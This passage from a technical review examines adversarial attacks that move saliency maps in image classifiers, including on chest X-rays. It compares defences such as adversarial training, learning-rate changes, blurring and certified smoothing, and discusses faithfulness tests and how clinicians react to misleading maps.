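Adversarial training changes the network itself. At each training step, the developer attacks the current network and then trains it to classify the attacked images correctly:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} \mathcal L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ are the weights, $y$ is the correct label and $\mathcal L$ is the classification loss. This standard form is called PGD-AT when the attack is multi-step. TRADES trains on clean images and penalises any difference between the class probabilities of the clean and attacked versions. MART increases that penalty for images on which the network gives the correct class a low probability. None of the three methods uses the saliency map.

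Hahnemann and colleagues compared them with six methods that do:

- X-PGD-AT, X-TRADES and X-MART add penalties for changes in the map.
- RAR, short for robust attributional regularisation, has a similar penalty but doesn't tie the maps to those of the original network.
- CRC, the cosine robust criterion, compares the maps of clean images with those of randomly perturbed copies.
- ATEX trains on images perturbed at right angles to the gradient.

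The experiment used CIFAR-10, Grad-CAM and three copies of ResNet20, a small convolutional network. The attacker knew the weights, had a perturbation budget of $\epsilon = 8$ out of 255 and tried to turn the saliency map into a square without changing the label. Hahnemann and colleagues re-tuned the attack for each defended network and ran it for 500 steps. A preliminary test showed that the attack needs at least 200 steps to bring the map as close to the target as it can, so a shorter attack would have made the defences look better than they are.

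The fooling rates below use the threshold chosen with human annotators. The last column gives the average distance between the attacked map and the same network's clean map.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Fooling rate | Distance from clean map |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 91.9% | 99.8% | 0.163 |
| PGD-AT | 76.1% | 0.3% | 0.014 |
| TRADES | 79.8% | 0.3% | 0.013 |
| MART | 74.6% | 0.1% | 0.013 |
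| X-TRADES | 88.1% | 0.2% | 0.011 |
| ATEX | 87.8% | 30.8% | 0.067 |
| CRC | 77.2% | 38.4% | 0.059 |
| X-MART | 83.5% | 69.2% | 0.041 |
| RAR | 87.1% | 98.3% | 0.079 |
| X-PGD-AT | 71.0% | 99.9% | 0.065 |

Ordinary adversarial training practically eliminated the square but lowered clean accuracy by 12 to 17 percentage points. When the attacker only tried to make the map as different as possible from the original, the average distance between the two was at most 0.023, compared with 0.329 for the undefended networks. This matters for other targets too, because a map that stays so close to the original can't have reached a region far from it.

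CRC reduced the fooling rate, but the attack still succeeded more than a third of the time, and the rate varied widely among the three networks. Random perturbations rarely point in the directions that a crafted perturbation uses, so training for stability under noise is a poor defence against crafted perturbations.

X-TRADES is the exception among the dedicated defences. It stopped attacks from moving the map to the square as well as ordinary training did, and lost only 4 points of accuracy. But these networks had trained on perturbations that don't change the label, and their labels remained easy to attack. When the attacker targeted both the label and the map, accuracy fell to 3 per cent, compared with 32 per cent for TRADES.

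### Why protecting the label also protects the map

Hahnemann and colleagues say the reason for this success is unclear, but their transfer experiments offer a clue. They trained the four methods that combine attacks with a map penalty on several kinds of attack, then tried to produce the square without changing the label. The table gives the fooling rates.

| Attack used during training | X-PGD-AT | RAR | X-MART | X-TRADES |
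|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change the label, ignore the map | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Change the label, keep the map | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Change the label, turn the map into a square | 1.3% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Change the label, make the map as different as possible | 1.6% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Keep the label, turn the map into a square | 99.9% | 98.3% | 69.2% | 0.2% |
| Keep the label, make the map as different as possible | 99.2% | 98.6% | 32.5% | 2.9% |

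The maps became hard to forge whenever the training attack tried to change the label. Training on the same attack used in the test, however, failed for three of the four methods. A perturbation that keeps the label leaves the classifier no error to correct, so the defence depends entirely on the map penalty.

ResNet20's architecture suggests why a robust label might be enough. The network ends by averaging each feature map over the picture and passing the averages through one linear layer. If Grad-CAM uses the raw class score, its weights are the same for every image, and the average of its map, before negative values are set to zero, equals the class score minus a constant. To move attribution from a dog to a square, the attacker has to darken the map's cells over the dog and brighten those in the square. If the attacker could darken the first set without brightening the second, the score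 for "dog" would fall and the label would probably change, which adversarial training prevents.

The simple gradient has no such link to the score, so the result may not hold for it. Mehrpanah and colleagues adversarially trained a ResNet-50 and attacked its simple gradient maps. Average sensitivity fell from 0.61 to 0.21. This is a clear improvement, but much smaller than the one for Grad-CAM on CIFAR-10. The two experiments also differ in images, networks and attacks.

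### Other targets, training time and limits of the test

Hahnemann and colleagues tested whether training against one target shape, such as a square, also protects against others. They trained networks against attacks that light up the left half of the saliency map and tested them against attacks that light up the right half, and vice versa. The fooling rate never exceeded 1 per cent. The experiment covered only X-PGD-AT, X-TRADES, X-MART and RAR, and its attacks also changed the label, which seems to be why the training works. Ordinary adversarial training doesn't require the defender to guess a target.

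Ordinary training is also the fastest option. One pass through the training data, an epoch, took 91 to 96 seconds with the three standard methods and about 600 seconds with the four that also attack or compare maps. CRC took 120 seconds per epoch and ATEX 757, but both ran for 200 epochs, following their original recipes, while ordinary training ran for 10. Total training time comes to about 15 minutes for PGD-AT, nearly 7 hours for CRC and 42 hours for ATEX.

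Repeating the whole study would take about 16,320 GPU hours, which explains why it used only one small network, one saliency method and images 32 pixels wide. Hahnemann and colleagues expect the findings to hold for larger networks and images, but have not tested this. An accuracy loss of 12 to 17 points may also be unacceptable, especially to a hospital or a carmaker.

The attack steers the network towards the correct label rather than the label the network originally gave. Under attack, the accuracy of the PGD-AT networks rose from 76 to 96 per cent, so for about a fifth of the pictures the attacker used part of the perturbation budget to correct a mistake. This may make the defended networks look slightly more robust than they are, but it can't explain the main result, because the fooling rate was just as low when the attacker also tried to change the label.

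### A network that always gives the same map

A network that produced the same map for every picture would pass most of these tests, just as constant maps get perfect stability scores. Its map would never move, so the fooling rate would be zero unless the map happened to look like the square. RAR's penalty encourages this behaviour because it compares only the clean and attacked maps of the network being trained.

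Hahnemann and colleagues therefore compare each defended network with the network it started from. With $\theta'$ for the original weights and $\theta^*$ for the defended ones, their fidelity measure is

$$\mathrm{Fid} = \mathbb E\big[d(h_{\theta'}(x),\, h_{\theta^*}(x))\big]$$

Both maps are of the clean image, and a lower value is better. A constant map would score badly because the original maps differ from image to image. TRADES scored 0.036, PGD-AT 0.044 and CRC 0.108. The Pearson correlations between the clean maps and the original ones were 0.78, 0.73 and 0.34, respectively. CRC therefore changed the maps of clean images a great deal and still failed to stop the attack.

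In the first table, attacks on X-PGD-AT moved the maps by only 0.065, less than half the distance for the undefended networks, yet nearly all of them reached the square. This may be because the clean maps had already moved towards the square during training. X-PGD-AT's fidelity score of 0.099 indicates that they had changed considerably before the attacks.

The measure has its own weakness, because it treats the original network's maps as the standard. A network that has lost 15 points of accuracy probably relies on different evidence, so an accurate map of it should look different. Low fidelity scores rule out a constant map but don't show that the maps are right.

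Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, point out that a perfectly stable map can still highlight a misleading region. They add a training penalty that pulls the Grad-CAM map towards a reference mask of the relevant area. However, a network can learn to produce a matching map without relying on the masked area for its prediction. Heo and colleagues used similar training to make networks highlight irrelevant areas with little loss of accuracy. Such a defence therefore also needs a test that removes or alters the highlighted pixels to see whether the prediction changes.

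### Larger learning rates and blurred feature maps

Two studies from 2026 explore simpler or less compute-intensive ways to stabilise maps through training. Mehrpanah and colleagues change only the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each training step. Large steps keep overshooting narrow valleys in the loss, so training ends up where the loss curves less as the weights change.

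To see why this affects images, consider the first layer, which multiplies the image $x$ by a weight matrix $W$. A small change $\delta$ to the image has the same effect as a particular change to the weights:

$$W(x+\delta) = \Big(W + \frac{W\delta x^\top}{\|x\|^2}\Big)x$$

If the loss is flat in the weights, it should therefore be fairly flat in the image too. Mehrpanah and colleagues use this idea to prove that, on average and approximately, a higher learning rate doesn't increase the largest curvature of the loss with respect to the image. They assume a smooth loss, training that has nearly converged, and a condition on how the sizes of the weights and activations vary with the learning rate.

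Their results for simple gradient maps on Imagenette were:

| Training | Accuracy, ResNet-50 | Sensitivity, ResNet-50 | Accuracy, ViT-B/16 | Sensitivity, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 77% | 0.61 | 67% | 0.11 |
| Larger learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | 73% | 0.07 |
| Penalty on the size of the gradient | 84% | 0.11 | 74% | 0.08 |
| Adversarial training | 78% | 0.21 | 68% | 0.08 |
| Softplus from the start of training | 75% | 0.10 | 63% | 0.07 |

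The larger learning rate matched the gradient penalty's robustness scores with about a quarter of the compute, and accuracy rose, so it is worth trying when training a network from scratch. But the attack used to produce these scores has little gradient to follow when a network is confident, so a network could appear robust only because it has become more confident. The scores also measure how much the saliency map changed, not whether an attacker could move it to a chosen region.

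A larger learning rate can have the opposite effect on attention maps in transformers. It increases the weights that produce the attention scores, which lets softmax concentrate nearly all the attention on a few patches. An attacker can then shift the attention further than if it had to stay spread out. Replacing softmax with a form of attention that doesn't normalise the weights restored the benefit of a larger learning rate, but it rules out reusing pretrained transformers.

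Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, keep adversarial training and add a blur inside the network. After the first block of layers, they apply a Gaussian filter to each feature map, combine the results using learned weights and add them to the unblurred maps. They aim to suppress fine fluctuations that make the gradient erratic.

Adversarial training alone made the maps sparser and more stable under Gaussian noise, and adding the blur made them more stable still. On CIFAR-10 the blur did not reduce accuracy, which was 80.8 per cent with it and 80.5 without it. On Imagenette it lowered accuracy from 70.8 to 66.6 per cent, while a network without either defence reached 96.3.

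Bhusal and colleagues also found that adversarial training worsened relative output stability on all three of their datasets. This measure divides the change in a map by the change in the network's raw class scores. The blur recovered some of the loss, but in their main results the undefended networks always scored best. Part of the worsening could come from the formula, because adversarial training makes the class scores change less, which raises the ratio even if the map is no less stable.

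In a study with 65 graduate students, the blurred networks' maps got the highest ratings, and 58 per cent of participants found them the easiest to understand. These ratings are useful evidence that the maps are clear, but not that they resist an attacker, because the stability tests used Gaussian noise. The comparison by Hahnemann and colleagues is more informative about resistance because its attacker had a target and could adapt to each defended network.

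### What a proof can guarantee

In all these tests, a stronger attack might succeed where the tested one failed. A certificate removes that doubt by proving a limit that holds for every perturbation up to a stated size, called the certificate's radius.

The simplest guarantee protects the order of two pixels. Suppose pixel $i$ outscores pixel $j$ by a gap $g$, and that within the radius the gap changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. Then no perturbation shorter than $g/L$ can flip the order. Certifying the whole set of top-$k$ pixels requires this for every pair of a top pixel and a lower one, so the smallest gap sets the certified radius. In a speckled gradient map, the pixels ranked 1,000th and 1,001st have almost the same score, so the certified radius for the top 1,000 is close to zero.

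Flattening the curvature reduces $L$ but doesn't widen the gaps. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations*, therefore train networks to do both, by minimising

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{class}} - \lambda_1\sum_{i\le k<j}(I_i - I_j) + \lambda_2\|H\|$$

where the pixels are in order of their original scores and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the weights of the two terms. Their theory concerns the "thickness" $\Theta_{ij}$, the average gap between two pixels along straight lines from the image to its perturbed versions. With $H_i$ for the $i$-th row of the Hessian, they state the lower bound

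$$\Theta_{ij} \;\ge\; I_i(x) - I_j(x) - \frac{\epsilon}{2}\,\|H_i(x)-H_j(x)\|_2$$

for perturbations of total length up to $\epsilon$, which here isn't a cap on each pixel.

Despite the title, this doesn't certify the map. The thickness can be positive even when the two pixels have swapped places, because a gap that falls steadily from 1 to −0.5 still averages 0.25. The bound also uses the curvature only at the original image. If the gap is largest there and shrinks in every direction, its gradient at that point is zero, and the formula wrongly puts the average gap at no less than the original one. As printed, the bound is an approximation for small perturbations. It can still be a sensible training goal, and Chen and colleagues report more stable rankings under attack with no loss of accuracy.

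Randomised smoothing gives a real guarantee, and one that applies directly to region shares. The defender adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of the image, normalises each copy's map to sum to one and averages the maps. If $\hat r(x)$ is a region's share in the averaged map, then for every perturbation $\delta$

$$\hat r(x+\delta) \;\le\; \Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}\big(\hat r(x)\big) + \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\Big)$$

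where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The worst case is a map that puts all its attribution in the region on one side of a flat boundary in the space of images and none on the other side. Moving the image towards the boundary by $\|\delta\|_2$ then has exactly the effect in the formula, and no other arrangement can do worse.

Suppose a cloud holds 10 per cent of the attribution and $\sigma$ is 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. The table converts the perturbation's length into the change per value on the 0 to 255 scale, assuming all values change equally.

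| Length of the perturbation | Most the cloud's share can be | Change per value, CIFAR-10 | Change per value, 224 by 224 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 19% | 0.5 | 0.07 |
| 0.25 | 39% | 1.2 | 0.16 |
| 0.50 | 76% | 2.3 | 0.33 |

A perturbation that uses the full budget of $\epsilon = 8$ has a length of 1.7 on CIFAR-10 and 12.2 on the larger picture. At either length, the formula allows almost all of the attribution to move to the cloud. For large photographs, the guarantee covers evenly spread changes of less than one intensity level, far below the budget of the attacks that moved the truck's map to the cloud.

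More noise would increase the radius proportionally, but the network has to work on the noisier images, and in the example from Kiourti and colleagues it already failed at a standard deviation of 0.04. The defender also has to estimate the average from samples. With 50 copies, a standard worst-case bound guarantees only that the estimate of the cloud's share is within 19 percentage points of the true value, at 95 per cent confidence. Narrowing that margin to 1.4 points takes 10,000 copies.

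The choice of measure matters for certificates too. The method in the 2024 paper on uniformly smoothed attributions draws noise evenly from a limited region and guarantees a minimum cosine similarity between the smoothed maps before and after a perturbation. In the eight-pixel example, swapping the object's scores with the background's left a cosine similarity of 0.73, so a certificate would have to guarantee a higher value to rule out such a swap.

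## What movable maps imply for trusting saliency explanations

The attacks suggest a simple argument against saliency maps:

1. A trustworthy explanation stays the same when neither the visible image nor the prediction changes.
2. A crafted perturbation changes a saliency map without visibly changing the image or the prediction.
3. Saliency maps are therefore not trustworthy.

The claim about crafted perturbations is well supported for undefended networks. The requirement that maps stay stable is more doubtful, because an accurate map sometimes has to change. How much readers should distrust a map also depends on what it is for and who handled the image.

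### Whether an accurate map has to stay the same

Ghorbani and colleagues don't conclude from their attacks that the saliency methods are broken. A simple gradient map describes the network's response at one image. The network responds differently at the perturbed image, so the two maps can differ and both be correct.

In the ReLU version of the two-unit model, the network's whole score came from region A before the attack and from region B afterwards, although the score was 1 both times. A map that still highlighted A after the attack would be stable but inaccurate, so not every accurate map can meet the stability requirement.

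Kiourti and colleagues also question the requirement. They argue that two images can look alike, or differ very little numerically, without being similar in terms of what the network has learned. A test that treats all such pairs as similar partly measures how well the network was trained. They therefore add a condition on the class score.

But their condition doesn't cover the two-unit case. The scores there are identical, so their definition counts the two images as similar and attributes a change inside the network to the saliency method. Only a comparison of the network's internal activations would show that it computed the same score differently. Kiourti and colleagues also want to measure a saliency method's robustness separately from the network's. It is hard to see how anyone could do this for the simple gradient. The network and the image fully determine the gradient, so the method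 has no instability of its own.

The reply by Ghorbani and colleagues defends the map as a description of one exact set of pixel values, but few people want to know only that. In their example, a network classifies a pathology image as malignant and the map highlights one section of it. A doctor might take a biopsy there or look for similar features in other patients. Both decisions depend on the map looking much the same for a nearly identical image, such as a second scan taken a moment later. Requiring stability is reasonable for these uses because the doctor's conclusion applies to more than that one image.

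Whether the method or the network is at fault matters to an engineer, though not to that doctor. If the network responds erratically, another accurate way of measuring its response won't help. Changing the network might, and adversarial training has made maps harder to move.

The reply is also most convincing for the simple gradient, which has a precise meaning. Grad-CAM's formula is less direct, and its maps for both images can be computed correctly and still be poor descriptions of what the network used.

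### Moving maps on medical images

Most of the attacks used everyday photographs, but Zhang, Chao and colleagues, in *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, tried to move the maps of chest X-rays. They trained two networks, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-121, to detect five findings, including an enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs, and tested them on 202 X-rays. For each finding, they perturbed the X-ray to pull its map towards a square in the top right corner without changing the prediction.

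The networks' AUC stayed at 0.88. AUC is the probability that a network scores a random X-ray with the finding higher than a random one without it. The table gives the structural similarity of the new maps to the originals and to the square, averaged over the five findings. XRAI scores whole regions using integrated gradients, and Guided Grad-CAM combines Grad-CAM with guided backpropagation.

| Saliency method | Original map, ResNet-152 | Original map, DenseNet-121 | Square, ResNet-152 | Square, DenseNet-121 |
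|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple gradient | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Gradient times input | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| XRAI | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

With every method, the maps ended up much closer to the square than to the originals. They may have been somewhat similar to the square beforehand, since two mostly dark maps agree wherever both are dark. Comparing the clean maps with the square would have provided a useful baseline. A radiologist who saw the target corner light up would probably suspect a fault, whereas a bright patch in the wrong part of a lung could do more harm.

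Zhang and colleagues summarise their results with their own measure, the correlation between how much the prediction changes and how much the map changes. It never exceeded 0.13 in this experiment. The similarity scores are better evidence, because the attack holds the prediction nearly constant, and with so little variation one would expect a correlation near zero in any case.

Zhang and colleagues also ran the opposite attack, which reverses the diagnosis but keeps the map. The AUC fell to between 0.01 and 0.05, meaning the networks ranked nearly every pair of X-rays in the wrong order, while the maps' similarity to the originals stayed between 0.76 and 0.88. For one patient, the estimated probability of a partly collapsed lung dropped from 67.1 to 2 per cent. They count this as a failure of the maps because they think a trustworthy map should change when the prediction does. That is debatable,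 because a network can rely on the same part of the lung and make the opposite prediction. Still, a familiar-looking map clearly doesn't guarantee that the prediction is sound.

Zhang and colleagues also tested X-rays altered in this way on a commercial prototype whose weights they didn't have. They crafted the perturbations on three networks of their own. The prototype's average AUC fell by 8.6 per cent, while its maps stayed nearly the same. The researchers didn't report trying to move the prototype's maps.

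Two radiologists then tried to pick out the altered X-ray in each of 270 pairs of original and altered images. Both had practised on 150 labelled pairs. The radiologist with 15 years of experience was right 121 times (45 per cent), and the one with 2 years was right 63 times (23 per cent). Zhang and colleagues conclude that the alterations are hard to spot and suggest that experience helps.

The figures don't quite support this. Guessing would give about 135 correct answers, with a standard deviation of about 8. The more experienced radiologist's score is compatible with guessing, but the other radiologist's is far too low. Someone who picks the wrong image in 77 per cent of pairs can apparently see a difference but is misreading it. If the readers could skip pairs, and skipped pairs counted as errors, that could explain the low score instead. Either way, a doctor in practice has no original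 to compare with, which makes an alteration harder to notice than it was in this test.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, by Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues, compares crafted perturbations with ordinary image defects on skin lesions, retinal scans and children's chest X-rays. It uses a top-k attack with a small perturbation limit of 2 out of 255, so its results show how much the maps can be disrupted, not whether they can be moved to a chosen region. The table gives the structural similarity to the original maps for a ResNet-50 on the skin lesion images.

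| Change to the image | Network accuracy | Grad-CAM++ | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafted perturbation | 91% | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| Lower contrast | 90% | 0.95 | 0.62 |
| JPEG compression | 77% | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| Speckle noise | 73% | 0.78 | 0.61 |

Lower contrast barely changed the Grad-CAM++ maps, while the crafted perturbation changed them a great deal. A hospital that tested only with ordinary defects would therefore overestimate how well these maps resist an attacker. (Compression and speckle noise also lowered the accuracy, so part of their effect on the maps may come from changed diagnoses.)

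Oddly, the similarity in the SmoothGrad column stays near 0.62 whatever was done to the image. SmoothGrad adds random noise each time it computes a map, so two maps of the same unaltered image would also differ a little, and the values may mostly reflect this. If so, SmoothGrad, which Repetto and colleagues call the most robust method for convolutional networks, could be more stable than they measured. Comparing two SmoothGrad maps of the same clean image would show whether the random noise explains the values.

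### Who could alter the image and gain by it

Most saliency maps have probably never been manipulated by an attacker, even if they could be. An attacker needs access to the image before the network processes it, and either the network's gradients or a great many queries. The attacker must also want to change the map more than the prediction. An engineer debugging a classifier on her own photographs doesn't need to worry about such an attack.

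A saboteur in a hospital could usually do more damage by changing the diagnosis than by moving the saliency map. Ghorbani and colleagues point out an exception when the map guides an intervention. If a doctor takes a biopsy where the map is brightest, moving the bright spot changes the biopsy site, and the doctor has no warning because the label "malignant" is still correct.

People with a stake in how a decision looks have a more obvious motive for moving a map. Suppose a supplier's model recognises pneumonia partly from a hospital's label printed on the X-ray. The supplier could prepare demonstration images whose maps highlight the lungs. A customer who uploads a fake to the detector of AI-generated photographs that Kuturin and colleagues studied could prepare the image so that the map highlights a blank wall, which would make a correct rejection look arbitrary.

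*Overcoming Adversarial Attacks for Human-in-the-Loop Applications* (2023) warns that an attacker can also manipulate a saliency map to disguise an adversarial image. Analysts who hope that a strange map will expose the attack may therefore miss it.

A little arithmetic shows how the possibility of tampering weakens a map as evidence. Suppose an untampered map highlights the lungs in 90 per cent of cases when the model relies on the lungs, and in 10 per cent of cases when it doesn't. Seeing the lungs light up is then nine times as likely if the model relies on them. Now let $t$ be the probability that an interested party altered the image to make the lungs light up regardless. The ratio becomes

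$$\frac{0.9(1-t)+t}{0.1(1-t)+t}$$

| Probability of tampering | How many times as likely the map is if the model relies on the lungs |
|---|---|
| 0% | 9 |
| 1% | 8.3 |
| 10% | 4.8 |
| 50% | 1.7 |
| 100% | 1 |

For the engineer, $t$ is practically zero, so the attacks barely weaken the evidence. In a dispute, the other side may be unable to show that $t$ is small, and if $t$ is 50 per cent the map is nearly worthless. So a forgeable map can't convince someone who doubts it if the person presenting it controlled the image and benefits from the result. A map that embarrasses the person who controlled the image keeps its value as evidence, because that person had no reason to forge it.

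Who has controlled the image therefore matters as much as how robust the map is. An auditor can choose test images that the supplier has never seen. In a dispute, the parties can compute the map from the original camera file, ideally one with a digital fingerprint recorded before the dispute began. Neither precaution helps if the supplier has altered the network, as Heo and colleagues did.

### Stable maps that are wrong

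A saliency map is robust if it changes little between neighbouring images, and faithful if it agrees with what the model uses. An accurate map can be fragile, as in the two-unit model. A stable map can also be wrong, which is just as important because someone who tests only for stability would approve it.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues proposed a test that catches some of these. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time from the output back towards the image, and recomputed the map after each layer. A network with random weights has lost what it learned about dogs, so any map that explained how it recognised a dog should change. In a related test, they compared the maps of a properly trained network with those of one trained on randomly shuffled labels.

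Simple gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when the weights changed, but guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM produced almost the same maps after the upper layers were randomized. The guided maps largely trace the edges in a picture, so they look convincing for nearly any photograph of an object.

Guided backpropagation was also the most stable of the six methods that Mehrpanah and colleagues attacked. A buyer who chose by stability alone would have picked a method that depends very little on the layers where the network makes its decision.

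The randomisation test is easy to pass, since it requires only that the map depend on the weights. Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, cite Grad-CAM's success in these tests as a reason for using it. Yet Hahnemann and colleagues moved nearly all the Grad-CAM maps of undefended networks. The test's result also depends on how it is scored. If the score is structural similarity, the proof by Binder and colleagues implies that a method with noisy maps can appear to react strongly to randomised weights.

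*Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* therefore combines the weight test with others. The paper asks whether a map

- marks the abnormality;
- changes when the weights become random;
- stays similar when the same kind of network is trained again;
- stays similar across different kinds of network.

*Gradient-Based Saliency Maps Are Not Trustworthy Visual Explanations* (Venkatesh, Mutasa and colleagues, 2024) applied four such criteria to X-rays of bones and joints. Five methods, including Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, passed the sensitivity test, but none met all four criteria.

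Two of these criteria reward agreement between networks, which isn't the same as faithfulness. Re Depaolini and Hasson show why in a study that trained ten versions of each of six pretrained architectures to predict how authentic people find AI-generated images, using 1,367 pictures. Several architectures predicted the ratings well, reaching about 80 per cent of the highest correlation that the noise in the ratings allows. Maps from versions of the same architecture usually agreed, but maps from different architectures generally agreed only weakly, even when the architectures predicted the ratings about equally well.

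Each of those maps could be faithful to its own network. But networks can predict well using different cues, so a psychologist can't learn from a map which cues people use. The agreement within an architecture is also less impressive than it sounds, because the ten versions shared the same frozen image-processing layers and differed only in a small part trained on top.

The same problem affects clinical localisation. Ridley reports in *Solving the 'black box'* that all seven saliency methods in a comparison were worse than radiologists at locating ten conditions on chest X-rays. This is a good reason not to use the maps to locate disease, but it doesn't establish that they are unfaithful to the network. If a network relies on a label printed on the X-ray, a faithful map should highlight that label.

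Direct tests of faithfulness remove pixels and measure how the output changes. Kiourti and colleagues replaced random sets of pixels with a baseline and computed the correlation between each set's total attribution and the resulting drop in the class score. SmoothGrad was the second most robust method by their measure but had the lowest faithfulness, while integrated gradients was less robust and more faithful. They ask whether there is a trade-off between robustness and faithfulness. On the small images, however, each set contained half of the pixel positions, and an image with that many pixels replaced is unlike those the network was trained on.

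Bhusal and colleagues found no such trade-off when they stabilised the network instead of averaging its maps. They scored a map's faithfulness by how quickly accuracy fell as they removed the pixels it ranked highest. For the simple gradient, adversarial training with their added blur raised the score from 0.20 to 0.24 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.13 to 0.19 on Imagenette. The gains are modest and the stability was against noise, but the results suggest that a more stable map need not be less faithful.

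Even this kind of test depends on the choice of what replaces a removed pixel. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* treats such choices as part of the definition of every method. It reports a comparison of six attribution methods in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Two methods can disagree that much without either being miscalculated, so calling a map "faithful" means little without specifying the input change whose effect the map is supposed to predict.

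### How people react to misleading maps

A moved map does harm only if someone acts on it. The best evidence on whether people do comes from experiments with maps that were misleading without tampering.

Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (*Fool Me Once?*, 2024) asked 85 doctors and medical students to check an AI system's suggested findings on 80 chest X-rays each. The suggestions were right 70 per cent of the time. For 20 of the X-rays, participants saw a Grad-CAM map alongside the suggestion. For the rest, they saw a written explanation, both or neither. Three radiologists had rated how much clinically correct information each explanation contained.

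Averaged over all cases, the type of explanation made no significant difference to accuracy. But accuracy was 4.9 percentage points lower than without an explanation in cases where a poor map accompanied a correct suggestion or a good map accompanied a wrong one.

Attackers could produce either mismatch on purpose. They might lead a doctor to reject a correct diagnosis by moving its map to an irrelevant area, or to accept a wrong one by moving its map to a plausible area. The 4.9 points are an average over both situations and over maps that were misleading by accident, so an attacker who chose the cases and the target area could perhaps do more damage.

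A randomised survey of hospital clinicians in 13 US states gives little support for the idea that doctors would notice when a map highlights something absurd. Jabbour and colleagues asked the clinicians to diagnose pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease in nine written cases. The Hospitalist reports that 226 clinicians saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw predictions alone.

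Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that clinicians' diagnostic accuracy rose 4.4 percentage points over the baseline when they used a standard model with explanations. When the model was systematically biased, accuracy fell by 11.3 points, and explanations didn't significantly reduce the harm. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* notes that these explanations visibly highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. If a map that shows a fault this clearly doesn't alert clinicians, a map that an attacker has made plausible is unlikely to.

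Accurate maps may not add much either. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Working alone, they were right 82.5 per cent of the time. This rose to 87.7 per cent when they saw the AI prediction and 88.5 per cent when they also saw a SmoothGrad map, but the gain from adding the map wasn't statistically significant.

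Maps do influence trust, however. The graduate students in the study by Bhusal and colleagues also rated how far each map led them to trust the model's classification, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 2.02 for ordinary networks, 3.08 for adversarially trained ones and 3.14 for those with the added blur. On CIFAR-10, one of the two datasets in the study, the ordinary network was the most accurate by about 10 percentage points. The students couldn't have known this because they judged single images, but the cleaner maps led them to place more trust in less accurate classifiers.

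In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) showed that deliberately misleading explanations can also manipulate domain experts' trust in a model, although the explanations they tested were not heat maps. *When AI Persuades* (2026) sets out an experiment on the framing of explanations that counts high trust in a wrong answer as a successful attack. The same measure would suit saliency maps.

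No published experiment seems to have shown people maps that an attacker had moved. *Overcoming Adversarial Attacks for Human-in-the-Loop Applications* cites a report that user trust after such attacks is poorly studied. It wouldn't be difficult to test this directly by giving doctors the same X-ray and prediction, randomly assigning each doctor the original or the moved map, and recording their diagnosis and where they would examine next.

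### Which test each use needs

A saliency map can be good enough for one purpose and useless for another, a distinction missing from the argument at the start. The right test for a map depends on how far the user wants to generalize beyond one image and on whether anyone else has a stake in what the map shows.

| Use | Noise test | Crafted-perturbation test | Faithfulness test |
|---|---|---|---|
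| Debugging one's own model | Needed if the conclusion rests on single pixels | Not needed if nobody else handles the images | The most important: randomise the weights, then alter the highlighted pixels and see whether the prediction changes |
| Clinical localisation | The most important to begin with: repeat the map across scanners, contrast settings and compression | Needed if anyone with a motive could alter the images | Needed, together with a check that the map marks the abnormality and a trial with doctors |
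| Audit of a supplier | Needed | Needed if the supplier provides or handles the test images | The most important, because the supplier could have trained the model to produce innocent-looking maps |
| Evidence in a dispute | Needed, but never sufficient | The most important: the attacker should know the network and the saliency method, and the map should come from the original file | Needed, because an untampered map can still be wrong |
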